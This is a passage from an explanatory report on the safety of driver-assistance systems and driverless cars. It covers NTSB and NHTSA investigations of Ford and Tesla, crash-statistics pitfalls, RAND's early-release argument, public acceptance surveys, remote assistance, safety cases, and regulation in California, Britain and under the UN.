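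Over-reliance was one of several causes. The NTSB found that the Fords' automatic braking probably could not detect a stationary car at night at highway speed. It also criticised Ford for allowing hands-free driving in work zones and cruising speeds up to 20 mph above the limit. In San Antonio, the Honda's driver had a blood alcohol level about four times the Texas legal limit, which may be why he had stopped in a traffic lane.

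Ford told CNN that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", according to KTVZ. That is compatible with the NTSB's criticism, which is about Ford's design of the system, not broken parts. Ford also promised to consider the recommendations seriously. Shepardson reported that NHTSA had three BlueCruise investigations pending at the time.

### Does partial automation reduce crashes?

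An inattentive driver with assistance could still be safer than an attentive one without it, if the system prevents more crashes than the inattention causes. In July 2024, IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), reported on crash and insurance claims records for Nissan and BMW models. They found little evidence that partial automation prevented crashes beyond what features such as automatic emergency braking already did.

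Claims data are useful because insurers collect them in the same way for every make, but they show only whether a car had the system, not whether it was on during the crash. Suppose a fifth of crashes happen on freeways, owners use the system for half of their freeway driving, and it halves the risk while it is on. Total claims would fall by only 5%, and differences between buyers could easily hide a change that small. The studies are therefore good evidence against a large overall benefit, but they don't rule out a modest benefit or harm.

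Tesla's finance chief reportedly called a car using Full Self-Driving, the company's more capable Level 2 system, "10x safer" than one driven by a person, and Musk has displayed a chart with a claim of 85% fewer crashes. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal cite both figures in a letter to NHTSA (Office of Senator Markey, 2026) and dispute them, relying largely on a Reuters investigation.

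People use driver assistance most where driving is easiest, which complicates any comparison of driving with and without it. In the following invented example, the system has no effect on safety.

| | Crashes per million miles | Miles with assistance | Miles without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeways | 1 | 9 million | 3 million |
| City streets | 4 | 1 million | 7 million |
| Total crashes | | 13 | 31 |
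| Average per million miles | | 1.3 | 3.1 |

Drivers appear to crash 58% less often when using assistance, but only because more assisted driving happens on freeways. Comparing crashes on the same type of road would remove this error, but drivers also switch assistance off in heavy rain or confusing traffic, and few datasets record that.

The senators mostly object to Tesla's choice of comparisons. Tesla compares its own cars with the average US car, which is much older. It also counts crashes in its own fleet only if an airbag deployed, but compares them with all crashes in which a vehicle needed towing. The effects of these two reasonable-looking choices can multiply. In a hypothetical case where half of tow-away crashes set off an airbag and newer cars have a third fewer crashes than average, a new car with no automation would look three times as safe as the average car.

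Tesla attributes a crash to Full Self-Driving if the system was on within five seconds of the impact, while NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. If the system puts the car in a bad position and the driver takes control six seconds before a crash, Tesla's count would leave that crash out. The 30-second window, however, can include crashes that the system had nothing to do with.

Tesla may never receive data on some crashes. During the Autopilot investigation, NHTSA found that Tesla mostly received data on crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes. A broken antenna or a weak mobile signal could stop even those reports. Tesla acknowledges in its safety report that connectivity and damage may affect what it records.

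Even a perfect comparison would measure the software and its supervisor together. If Full Self-Driving made a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and its drivers corrected 999 in every 1,000, the pair would crash once in a million miles, which is a respectable record. Without the driver, the car would crash 1,000 times as often. The figures for supervised cars therefore don't show how safe Tesla's driverless taxis are.

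### Full Self-Driving under investigation

Full Self-Driving follows a route on city streets as well as freeways and relies on cameras alone. Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021 and introduced software meant to detect when glare, fog or dust impairs the cameras. NHTSA has been investigating since October 2024 whether this software fails to warn drivers, and it upgraded the investigation in March 2026. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* describes the upgrade as the step that usually comes before a recall. The investigation now covers 3.2 million cars, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*.

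NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, Tesla's system did not recognise common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no warning until immediately before the impact. NHTSA thinks limits in how Tesla labelled its data may have led the company to report too few such crashes. NHTSA has yet to analyse six more incidents, according to its *EA26002 Open Resume* (2026).

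The fatal crash happened in November 2023. Tesla reported it on 27 June 2024 and began work on better detection software the next day. Tesla concluded that the new software might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. The company has also announced a way of processing camera data that it says eliminates the glare problem, but in March NHTSA still did not know which cars had it.

In July NHTSA asked for those details, the miles driven in each mode, and the material behind an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". In the letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA raises the possibility that drivers in the nine crashes did not know that the system was impaired or that they had to intervene. A driver who can see fog still cannot tell how much of the road the software can no longer detect. Laboratory studies suggest that people handle failures badly when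 there is no alert.

In October 2025, NHTSA opened a separate investigation into traffic violations, covering 2.88 million cars, after 58 reports of Teslas running red lights, changing lanes into oncoming traffic and making similar mistakes. The reports included 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026) by the Chinese news agency Xinhua (新华社). Tesla had not responded when Xinhua published the article, but it had updated the software that week.

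NHTSA also investigates individual crashes. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 hit a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver was reportedly using driver assistance, and the cause is not yet known. NHTSA has opened nearly 50 special investigations since 2016 into Tesla crashes involving driver-assistance systems, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026).

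### The crash reports of 2026

Tesla reported 236 crashes involving driver assistance for July 2026, its highest monthly total and 75% more than the 135 it reported for March. Four of the July crashes killed seven people in total, according to *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026). In one, a Model 3 being used for ride-hailing turned left across the path of a motorcycle in Upper Marlboro, Maryland. Both people on the motorcycle and a passenger in the Tesla died.

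Tesla's reports confirm that driver assistance was on in all four crashes, but not that it caused them. The public can't easily judge the cause because Tesla redacts these reports, as it does those on its robotaxis. Lambert (2026), in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, writes that Tesla has withheld the crash description in 99.9% of its driver-assistance reports as confidential business information, a practice almost no other carmaker follows.

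Tesla files about 85% of US reports of crashes involving Level 2 systems. Lambert points out that Tesla owners probably also drive more assisted miles than owners of any other make, so the total is not necessarily alarming. If assisted mileage rose by 75% between March and July, as crashes did, the crash rate did not change.

Tesla's rivals may also be missing many of their crashes. Ford's cars do not signal the company when an airbag deploys, so Ford cannot report a crash unless it learns of it some other way. The NTSB concluded that the federal database probably does not reflect the full extent of Level 2 crashes. Ford's low count and Tesla's high count are therefore both weak evidence about safety.

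The senators want NHTSA to collect mileage data along with crash reports. NHTSA has described its reporting rule as a way to detect defects early, not to compare companies. The rule serves that purpose reasonably well, since the low-visibility investigation began with four reports filed under it.

### Product names and the Benavides verdict

NHTSA's Autopilot analysis also criticised the product's name for suggesting that the driver is not in control, whereas other carmakers generally use words such as "assist" or "team". In December 2025 a California judge ruled that Tesla's marketing of Autopilot was deceptive. Tesla now adds "(Supervised)" to the name Full Self-Driving and tells owners that the features require active supervision and do not make the car autonomous. How much the name affects behaviour is still uncertain. The IIHS survey found more misplaced confidence among users of Super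 Cruise, whose name implies much less automation, than among Autopilot users.

Courts have also had to divide the blame between driver and carmaker. On 25 April 2019, a man in Florida was driving a Model S on Autopilot when he dropped his phone and bent down to pick it up. The car ran a stop sign and a red light at a junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

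In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a bystander's death in a Model S crash. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). Tesla called the verdict wrong and argued that the driver alone was at fault because he was not looking at the road and was speeding with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot.

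Tesla's argument about the accelerator is serious, since a car that brakes while its driver is pressing the accelerator could be dangerous in other situations. The jury also assigned most of the blame to the driver. But NHTSA's findings support the view that a carmaker shares responsibility when it can foresee that drivers will stop watching the road and its checks do not prevent this.

Tesla appealed, and in July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting the company. They argued that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation. They asked the court to overturn the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, as they say Florida law requires. That limit would reduce the punitive damages from $200 million to about $129 million, and the total Tesla owes from $243 million to about $172 million.

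## How rare failures shape decisions to deploy

Companies and regulators have to decide whether to deploy cars that will sometimes fail, and whether to keep them on the road after a failure. They make these decisions before courts decide who pays for a crash.

### One failure in ten million miles

Suppose a fault makes a driverless car do something dangerous once every 10 million miles. A single car driving 12,000 miles a year would do it about once in 830 years. A fleet driving 4 million miles a week, a little more than Waymo averaged in the first half of 2026, would do it every two and a half weeks.

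| Fleet's miles per week | Average time between failures | Failures per year |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 4.8 years | 0.2 |
| 400,000 | 25 weeks | 2 |
| 4 million | 2.5 weeks | 21 |
| 40 million | 42 hours | 208 |

The risk per mile is the same in every row, but a company with the smallest fleet could easily operate for years without learning of the fault. Waymo started updating its cars about six weeks after the first known school-bus violation. A company that drove 4 million miles a week and took as long to respond could expect two or three more failures before its updates began.

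At the injury crash rates Waymo publishes, the same fleet would have about 12 fewer injury crashes a week than human drivers, or 31 fewer between one of these failures and the next. If only total harm matters, the cars should keep running, but much of the dispute over deployment is about whether other things matter too.

### RAND's case for early release

*The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) made the best-known argument for judging by the total. It compared letting the public buy automated cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. The model made assumptions about how quickly people replace their cars, how quickly automated cars improve, how much more people drive, and whether ordinary cars also become safer. It also assumed that automated cars improve faster when they drive more miles.

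Kalra and Groves examined 500 scenarios for the release of self-driving cars. Releasing the cars early saved more lives than waiting in most scenarios over the short term, and in all of them over the long term. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of these scenarios.

| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
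| Safety at release | 10% better than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
| Time until they drive 80% of US miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Hardly any of this gain comes from the first cars. If 40,000 people a year die on the roads, and automated cars drive 5% of the miles and are 30% safer, they save 600 lives a year. Once they drive 60% of the miles and are 90% safer, they save 21,600 a year. Early release brings these larger savings sooner, so the difference of 520,000 lives comes mostly from the 20-year wait.

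A shorter wait would lead to far fewer deaths, and Waymo's record suggests that a developer may not need 20 years or mass sales to make its cars much safer than human drivers. IIHS found that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles, and the company's fleet has fewer than 5,000 cars. But that record covers surface streets in a few cities, whereas RAND modelled cars for the general public.

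A 10% threshold would also be almost impossible to enforce. Proving a 10% lower death rate by Kalra and Paddock's method would take roughly 50 billion miles of driving. A regulator who tried to admit only cars that were 10% safer than human drivers would probably admit some that were more dangerous. Kalra acknowledged that nobody had an accepted way to tell when a car had reached a given level of safety.

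She also warned that a backlash after one crash could stop the industry and cause more deaths than any delay. She thought the best threshold was probably "somewhere in between" slightly better than average and nearly perfect. Her husband was then president of Nuro, a self-driving company. RAND disclosed this and said that neither he nor his employers had influenced the report, which had been peer-reviewed.

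### Why a better average may not be enough

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon, argues that a lower average crash rate does not excuse particular kinds of bad driving. The law does not excuse a reckless act because the driver is usually careful, and Koopman thinks it should treat companies the same way.

Koopman's clearest example is Waymo, which refused when the Austin school district asked it to stop operating while school buses were loading and unloading. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, he points out that the company could also have put safety drivers in its cars or routed the cars away from the buses. He argues that a person who broke the school-bus law dozens of times would probably have lost their licence. He proposes a points system that would force a fleet to stop operating, or to avoid certain conditions, after repeated dangerous violations.

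A points system would have to allow for mileage. At 4 million miles a week, a fleet drives as far as about 17,000 ordinary drivers, who would also commit plenty of violations. Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's cars were perhaps ten times worse than people around school buses, while Waymo says they are better. Neither has published the count of encounters that would settle the question. But unlike 17,000 separate drivers, a fleet can repeat one mistake after its operator knows about it, and Koopman's case is strongest for those repetitions.

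Restricting a self-driving fleet can cause few extra injuries if the restriction is narrow. Suppose that pausing Waymo's service in Austin during school bus hours moved 100,000 miles a month to human drivers. At the rates Waymo publishes for the city, this would cause about one extra injury crash every four months, probably a minor one. A fleet's lower average crash rate is therefore a good reason to keep it running in general, but a weak reason to refuse a restriction on the few hours or roads where it is known to fail.

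Driverless cars could also make roads safer on average while shifting risk onto some groups. For example, a city's road deaths could fall from 100 a year to 60 while deaths among cyclists rose from 5 to 10. Waymo's figures show no such shift onto cyclists or pedestrians, as injury crashes fell by 86% for cyclists and 93% for pedestrians. However, children leaving buses and crews working in closed lanes are such small groups that an increase in their risk would barely change those totals.

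### How safe the public wants the cars to be

*How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) asked Americans how safe a self-driving car would have to be for them to ride in it. In the first of three studies, with 1,745 people in the analysis, only 11% would ride in one that was 10% safer than the average driver. People who thought they drove more safely required a safer car, and the median participant believed that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did.

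That question did not let people rate themselves below average, so the researchers asked 896 people in a second study what share of US drivers they thought they were safer than. The median answer was 76%. In a third study, the researchers told half of 1,925 online participants that most people overrate their own driving. Those participants lowered their opinion of their own driving and accepted less safe human drivers, but did not significantly lower the standard they set for self-driving cars. On average, participants in that study wanted a human taxi driver to be safer than 68% of drivers and a self-driving car to be safer than 79%.

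Nees (2019), in *Safer than the average human driver (who is less safe than me)?*, asked US drivers separately about riding in self-driving cars, buying them and allowing them on public roads. Most wanted the cars to be safer than they believed they were as drivers before allowing them on public roads. The question about permission matters more for regulation, because pedestrians don't choose which cars drive past them.

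Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, measured indirectly how safe people require self-driving cars to be. They showed 499 people in China a range of risks, such as one road death a year for every 10,000 people. Half judged these as risks from human-driven cars and half as risks from self-driving cars. By comparing the risk that the same share of each group would accept, the researchers calculated that self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven cars to be equally accepted. *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, by Liu, Wang and Vincent, reused the Chinese answers and added 549 people in South Korea.

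| How many times safer self-driving cars had to be | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Injury | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Death | 5.5 | 4.7 |

Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes makes its cars 5.6 times as safe, so they would pass in both countries by that measure. Its record is still too short to tell whether they would pass on deaths.

People may not act on these answers. Half of the Korean participants would accept human driving only if it killed no more than one person in 100,000 a year, but the real figure was 8.5, and Koreans still drive. The surveys suggest that people hold machines to a stricter standard than human drivers, but they are less reliable as a measure of how strict it is. Lower trust may explain the stricter standard. In a separate experiment in the same paper, 292 Chinese students accepted less risk from a self-driving car than from a taxi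 driver with the same safety record because they trusted the car less.

Most Americans are still uncomfortable with the idea of riding in a driverless car, even though driverless services now operate. In a February survey reported in Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (2026), 71% said they would be uncomfortable riding in one, and 7% said they would be very or extremely comfortable. A University of California, Berkeley survey found that 72.5% of riders trusted the cars' safety, but only 51% of pedestrians and cyclists in San Francisco trusted the cars, according to California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). This gap may exist because riding builds trust or because people who already trust the cars are more likely to ride.

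### Limits, small steps and safe stops

The simplest way to deal with rare situations is to restrict cars to a narrow operating domain, so that they avoid many of them. But the car must then recognise when conditions have moved outside that domain, which can be as hard as driving in them. Waymo's cars drove into floodwater even after detecting it.

Gradual expansion limits the harm while a company learns. But as the first table shows, a fleet small enough to do little damage is also too small to reveal a rare fault. California requires 50,000 miles of testing at each stage before a company can move on to the next. This requirement can catch a car that is plainly unready, but a fault that appears once in 10 million miles has only a 0.5% chance of showing up in that distance.

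A car that is unsure can also stop, but it may then block other people. During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one waited on hold for 53 minutes. School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* describes a police officer in Austin who had to leave the response to a mass shooting to move a stalled Waymo.

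Software that checks for faults can cause failures of its own. In October 2021 a test car run by Pony.ai hit a road divider and a sign in California. A diagnostic check had apparently flagged a harmless rounding difference as an error in the car's location and switched the driving system off, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds. Detecting a fault helps only if the car can still steer itself to a stop.

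California's new rules deal with some of the harm from stopped cars. Companies must answer emergency officials within 30 seconds and direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an electronic order. They must also report each time a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane and a person has to drive or retrieve it, and say whether several got stuck at once.

### Remote assistance

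Waymo has about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at a time for some 3,000 cars, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). About half of its agents are in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest are in the Philippines. The US staff include a team that handles collisions, police and towing.

These numbers come from an inquiry that Senator Edward Markey began in February 2026. His office sent 14 questions to seven companies. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), the office's report, states that all seven refused to disclose how often their cars need help.

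Waymo's staffing limits how much help its cars can receive. Seventy agents can provide 4,200 minutes of help an hour. If all 3,000 cars were on the road, each could receive at most 1.4 minutes an hour on average, so agents cannot supervise most of the driving. But with about 43 cars for each agent, the system works only while few cars need help at once.

The inquiry criticised Waymo for being the only one of the seven companies with overseas agents, who hold local driving licences instead of US ones. Their communication delays were also longer, at 250 milliseconds each way compared with 150 for Waymo's US agents. May Mobility's worst-case delay was 500 milliseconds, and Tesla and Aurora gave no figures.

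The extra tenth of a second probably matters little when a stopped car sends an agent a question, because the agent needs far longer than that to look at the video and answer. The scene can also change in the meantime. Delay matters much more if the agent steers, and Markey's office cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Tesla told the inquiry that its staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour, so its missing figures are more serious than Waymo's longer delay.

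A better reason for concern about overseas agents is that they may not know local traffic law, but the only wrong answer that federal investigators have described came from an agent in Michigan. That case also weakens the companies' assurance that their cars would reject dangerous advice. California now requires remote staff to hold a driving licence, and the state's DMV has confirmed that a foreign licence counts.

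### Safety cases and UL 4600

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It might include the claim that a car will stay stopped for a school bus until the bus's signals end. The supporting argument could be that the car detects buses reliably, prioritizes staying stopped over clearing the way, and refers uncertain cases to remote staff. The evidence would include test results for each step and the remote staff's error rate. The engineers would also have to state their assumptions, for instance that later updates will not change the car's priorities.

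Laying out the argument this way makes its weak points easier to find. Waymo's August 2025 software release would have contradicted the assumption about updates, and the answer from Michigan would have been evidence against the claim about remote staff. Test mileage alone would not have revealed either weakness in advance.

The best-known guide to writing a safety case for a driverless vehicle is UL 4600, a voluntary standard whose drafting Koopman led and which the US organisation Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020. It lists subjects that a safety case has to address and calls for an independent assessment, but it does not set a maximum crash rate. It also requires the company to choose measurements that would show, once the cars are in service, whether a claim in the safety case is false.

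A safety case is still an argument by the company that wants to deploy the car. It can be well organised and yet leave out a hazard nobody thought of. An independent assessor can challenge the reasoning but may have no more experience of the missing hazard than the engineers do. A safety case can therefore justify a limited launch better than it can justify a claim that the car is safe in every city and season.

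### What the law requires

| Jurisdiction | Main test | Who judges it before release | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | Vehicle safety standards | The manufacturer | In force; no national law on driverless cars |
| California | Staged testing and a safety case | State DMV | Adopted 28 April 2026, with some provisions phased in |
| Great Britain | At least as safe as careful and competent human drivers | Transport secretary | Act passed in 2024; safety principles in draft in June 2026 |
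| UN regulation | No unreasonable risk; at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver | National approval authority | Adopted 24 June 2026 |
| China | National rule that builds on the UN draft | Chinese authorities | Outlined to UN delegates in January 2026 |

US carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards. These standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, but none tests how well software drives, so self-certification provides little evidence about rare failures. Tesla certified that the Cybercab, which has no pedals, steering wheel or mirrors, meets every applicable standard. NHTSA is auditing the car to find out how far that certification depended on Tesla deciding that some standards do not apply. Even if Tesla was right to exclude those standards, the certification would not show how the car behaves in roadworks.

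Federal regulators control driving behaviour mainly after a car's release, through defect investigations and recalls. The House of Representatives passed a bill for a national framework in September 2017, but it did not become law. In July 2026 Axios described legislation in Congress as stalled. Koopman suggests adding federal tests of how cars respond to school buses, red lights, pedestrian crossings and railway crossings. He accepts that passing would not prove a car safe, but the tests would keep out clearly incapable cars and make a recall easier to justify.

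California assesses companies before they deploy their vehicles as well as after. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) explains that a company must first test with a safety driver, then without one, and prepare a safety case before it can offer commercial service. Robotaxi companies must also meet the state Public Utilities Commission's requirements, which the new rules leave unchanged, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

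The most useful change for dealing with rare failures may be the DMV's power to restrict part of a service. Under the 2018 rules it could only suspend or revoke a permit, which may have made it reluctant to act. It can now limit a company's fleet size and the roads, hours, speeds or weather in which its cars operate. The freeway ban on Waymo in November 2026 was such a restriction, and the company's city service kept running. Police can also issue a notice to a company when its car breaks a traffic law, although the rules set no specific penalty.

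British law sets a stricter standard than the average driver. It requires the government to write safety principles that aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and for safer roads overall. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) sets out ten draft principles, including obeying traffic law, responding to hazards early, and avoiding a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users. This last principle addresses the objection about shifting risk more directly than a crash rate can.

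The department considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but left it out of the draft. Early British fleets will be too small to produce statistically meaningful results, and collision figures become available only after a car has been authorised. Officials would instead judge how a car drives, much as a driving examiner does. This is practical, but an examiner sees mostly ordinary situations, so a car could pass and still have a fault that appears once in 10 million miles.

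People in six public workshops moderately supported the standard, and supported it more once they understood that it required better driving than average. Many found its wording ambiguous. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). Beyond the Vote (2026) reports that the government expected the full framework by late 2027.

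The UN rules use nearly the same standard and consist of two legal texts. One is a regulation for countries whose authorities approve each vehicle type before sale. The other is a global technical regulation that countries such as the United States can base their own rules on. Both require a safety case, an audited system for managing safety, and monitoring after release. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the global text sets no single performance figure for cars to meet.

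According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the rules were expected to take effect about a month after the June vote, but Britain's transport department gave early 2027 as the date for the regulation it will use. The United States supported the global text and planned to seek public comment on it, according to meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), but US law still relies on self-certification by manufacturers. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the international motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules as a beginning but cautioned against treating them as "definitive validation of this technology".

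In January 2026, China's delegate told the same UN working party that China's regulation was based on the UN draft, with additional and more detailed provisions. If China keeps this approach, its companies will have to prepare much of the same evidence as their foreign rivals. But China still publishes no crash records for driverless cars, and common rules do not by themselves make such records public.

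### Monitoring after release

All these systems depend on noticing failures once the cars are in service. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said the US data system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". For example, the damage threshold for reporting a crash can be misleading, because a light knock that would be cheap to repair on an ordinary car may break an expensive sensor on a driverless one.

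Besides mileage, IIHS wants companies to report whether airbags deployed and how badly people were hurt, using the same scales as other federal crash databases. The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, a trade group, has also recommended a national data repository. These changes would make crash rates comparable, but they would miss incidents in which a car dangerously passes a school bus without hitting anyone. Regulators need reports of dangerous behaviour to find those incidents, and they need to know how often the cars encountered the same situation.

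California now requires mileage and crash reports from companies in commercial service as well as those still testing, and would keep requiring crash reports even if the federal government stopped requiring them. It has replaced disengagement reports with reports of system failures, stuck cars and, during testing, hard braking. Hard braking could point to hazards that the software detects late, but a car won't brake for a hazard it never detects.

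Regulators still learn of some failures from the public. On 9 October 2026, NHTSA began evaluating a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists no crashes or injuries, and the evidence submitted with the petition was three video links. The agency has not yet decided whether to grant the petition.
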